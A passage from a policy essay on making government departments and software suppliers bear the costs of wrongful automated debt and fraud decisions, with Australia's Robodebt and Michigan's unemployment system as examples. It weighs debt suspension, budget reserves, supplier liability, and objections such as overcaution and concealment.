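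Suspending debts under appeal stops the department from collecting money that a claimant may not owe. Michigan agreed to do this when it settled a pandemic-era lawsuit for $55 million. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025), the agency will not collect an overpayment until the claimant has used up every appeal and had a chance to ask for a waiver. The policy also delays repayment by some people who were overpaid.

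Suspension does nothing for people who never appeal. Teddy Broe, who sued alongside Bauserman, said he did not protest at first because he had not received the agency's messages. By the time he did, he owed more than $8,000. A department should also have to confirm that it has reached the person before it treats a debt as final.

Unlike either remedy, a reserve would make the minister pay something at launch. The department would set aside part of its own budget then to cover the errors it expected, and would get the money back as independent checks showed fewer errors. This would bring the cost forward and charge it to the budget the minister hopes to gain from.

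Robodebt shows how much difference a reserve might have made. After the 2015 pilot, the department could have worked out that about 520,000 of its planned debts would depend on averaging. The eventual refunds averaged about A$1,970 each. Reserving that amount for every such debt would have totalled roughly A$1 billion, about two-thirds of the A$1.5 billion the government expected to save. Nobody knew the average refund in 2015, and many people would never have paid, but even a much smaller reserve would have forced someone to estimate how many of the debts would be wrong. The assurers should make that estimate, because a department has a reason to keep it low.

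Supplier liability is most useful for faults the supplier controls, such as software that counts the same earnings twice. The contract could make the supplier pay a fixed sum for each wrong decision its code causes, up to a limit it can insure, and remove that limit if the supplier hides a fault. Medicare already withholds a company's fee for a case when the patient wins an appeal, but that only cancels the company's gain from the wrongful refusal.

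Suppliers will charge more for accepting such risks, and small firms may not bid. Suppliers will also refuse liability for a launch date they advised against. This could help, because a minister who wanted to keep the date would have to accept the risk in writing.

### Objections to liability

Officials who fear being sued may avoid useful systems or stop looking for fraud. This is a good reason not to make individual officials pay for honest mistakes, and it is the usual defence of qualified immunity. The argument is weaker when the department pays the damages, though the amount still matters.

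The fraud model with two possible thresholds, described earlier, shows why. The higher threshold flagged 19,600 fewer honest people but missed 2,000 more wrong claims. If each missed claim costs £1,500, the higher threshold loses £3 million. If the department owes £200 to each person it wrongly flags, the higher threshold saves £3.9 million in compensation, so the department should choose it. At £100 a person, the saving falls to £2 million and the lower threshold becomes cheaper. Compensation set far above the real harm would make the department let too much fraud through.

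Bridge Michigan reports that Michigan's unemployment agency paid billions to fraudsters during the pandemic. Overcaution caused by the MiDAS lawsuits is unlikely to be the main reason, because other states also lost large sums as they hurried to pay people who had lost their jobs. A department should also owe compensation when it wrongly delays or refuses help, so that doing nothing is not the safest choice.

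Compensation claims can also take money from services. In Michigan, the legislature provided the settlement money (MIRS News, *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit*, 2022). That protects the agency's services but removes most of its reason to be careful. Charging the agency instead could leave fewer staff to answer claimants. A reserve taken from a new system's expected savings avoids part of this problem because the agency has not yet spent that money.

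Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. In the further Robodebt settlement, lawyers, administrators and the company that financed the appeal may receive up to A$108.5 million between them, a fifth of the total. That company has since appealed over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). One argument for automatic repayment is that it avoids most of these costs. But without the lawyers, many victims would have received only their own money back.

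The most serious objection to liability is that it may encourage concealment. A department that expects to pay for every error it admits has a reason not to look for errors. The concern is serious because the Robodebt officials did hide evidence, and the 2021 settlement went through before the most damaging documents became public.

Governments can reduce that incentive by charging departments less for errors they report themselves than for errors outsiders find. They can also have assurers, rather than departments, check a random sample of decisions for errors. Courts can help by reopening settlements that rest on incomplete evidence. Reopening one in Australia raised its cost from A$112 million to more than A$660 million, but the officials who withheld the evidence will not pay any of it.
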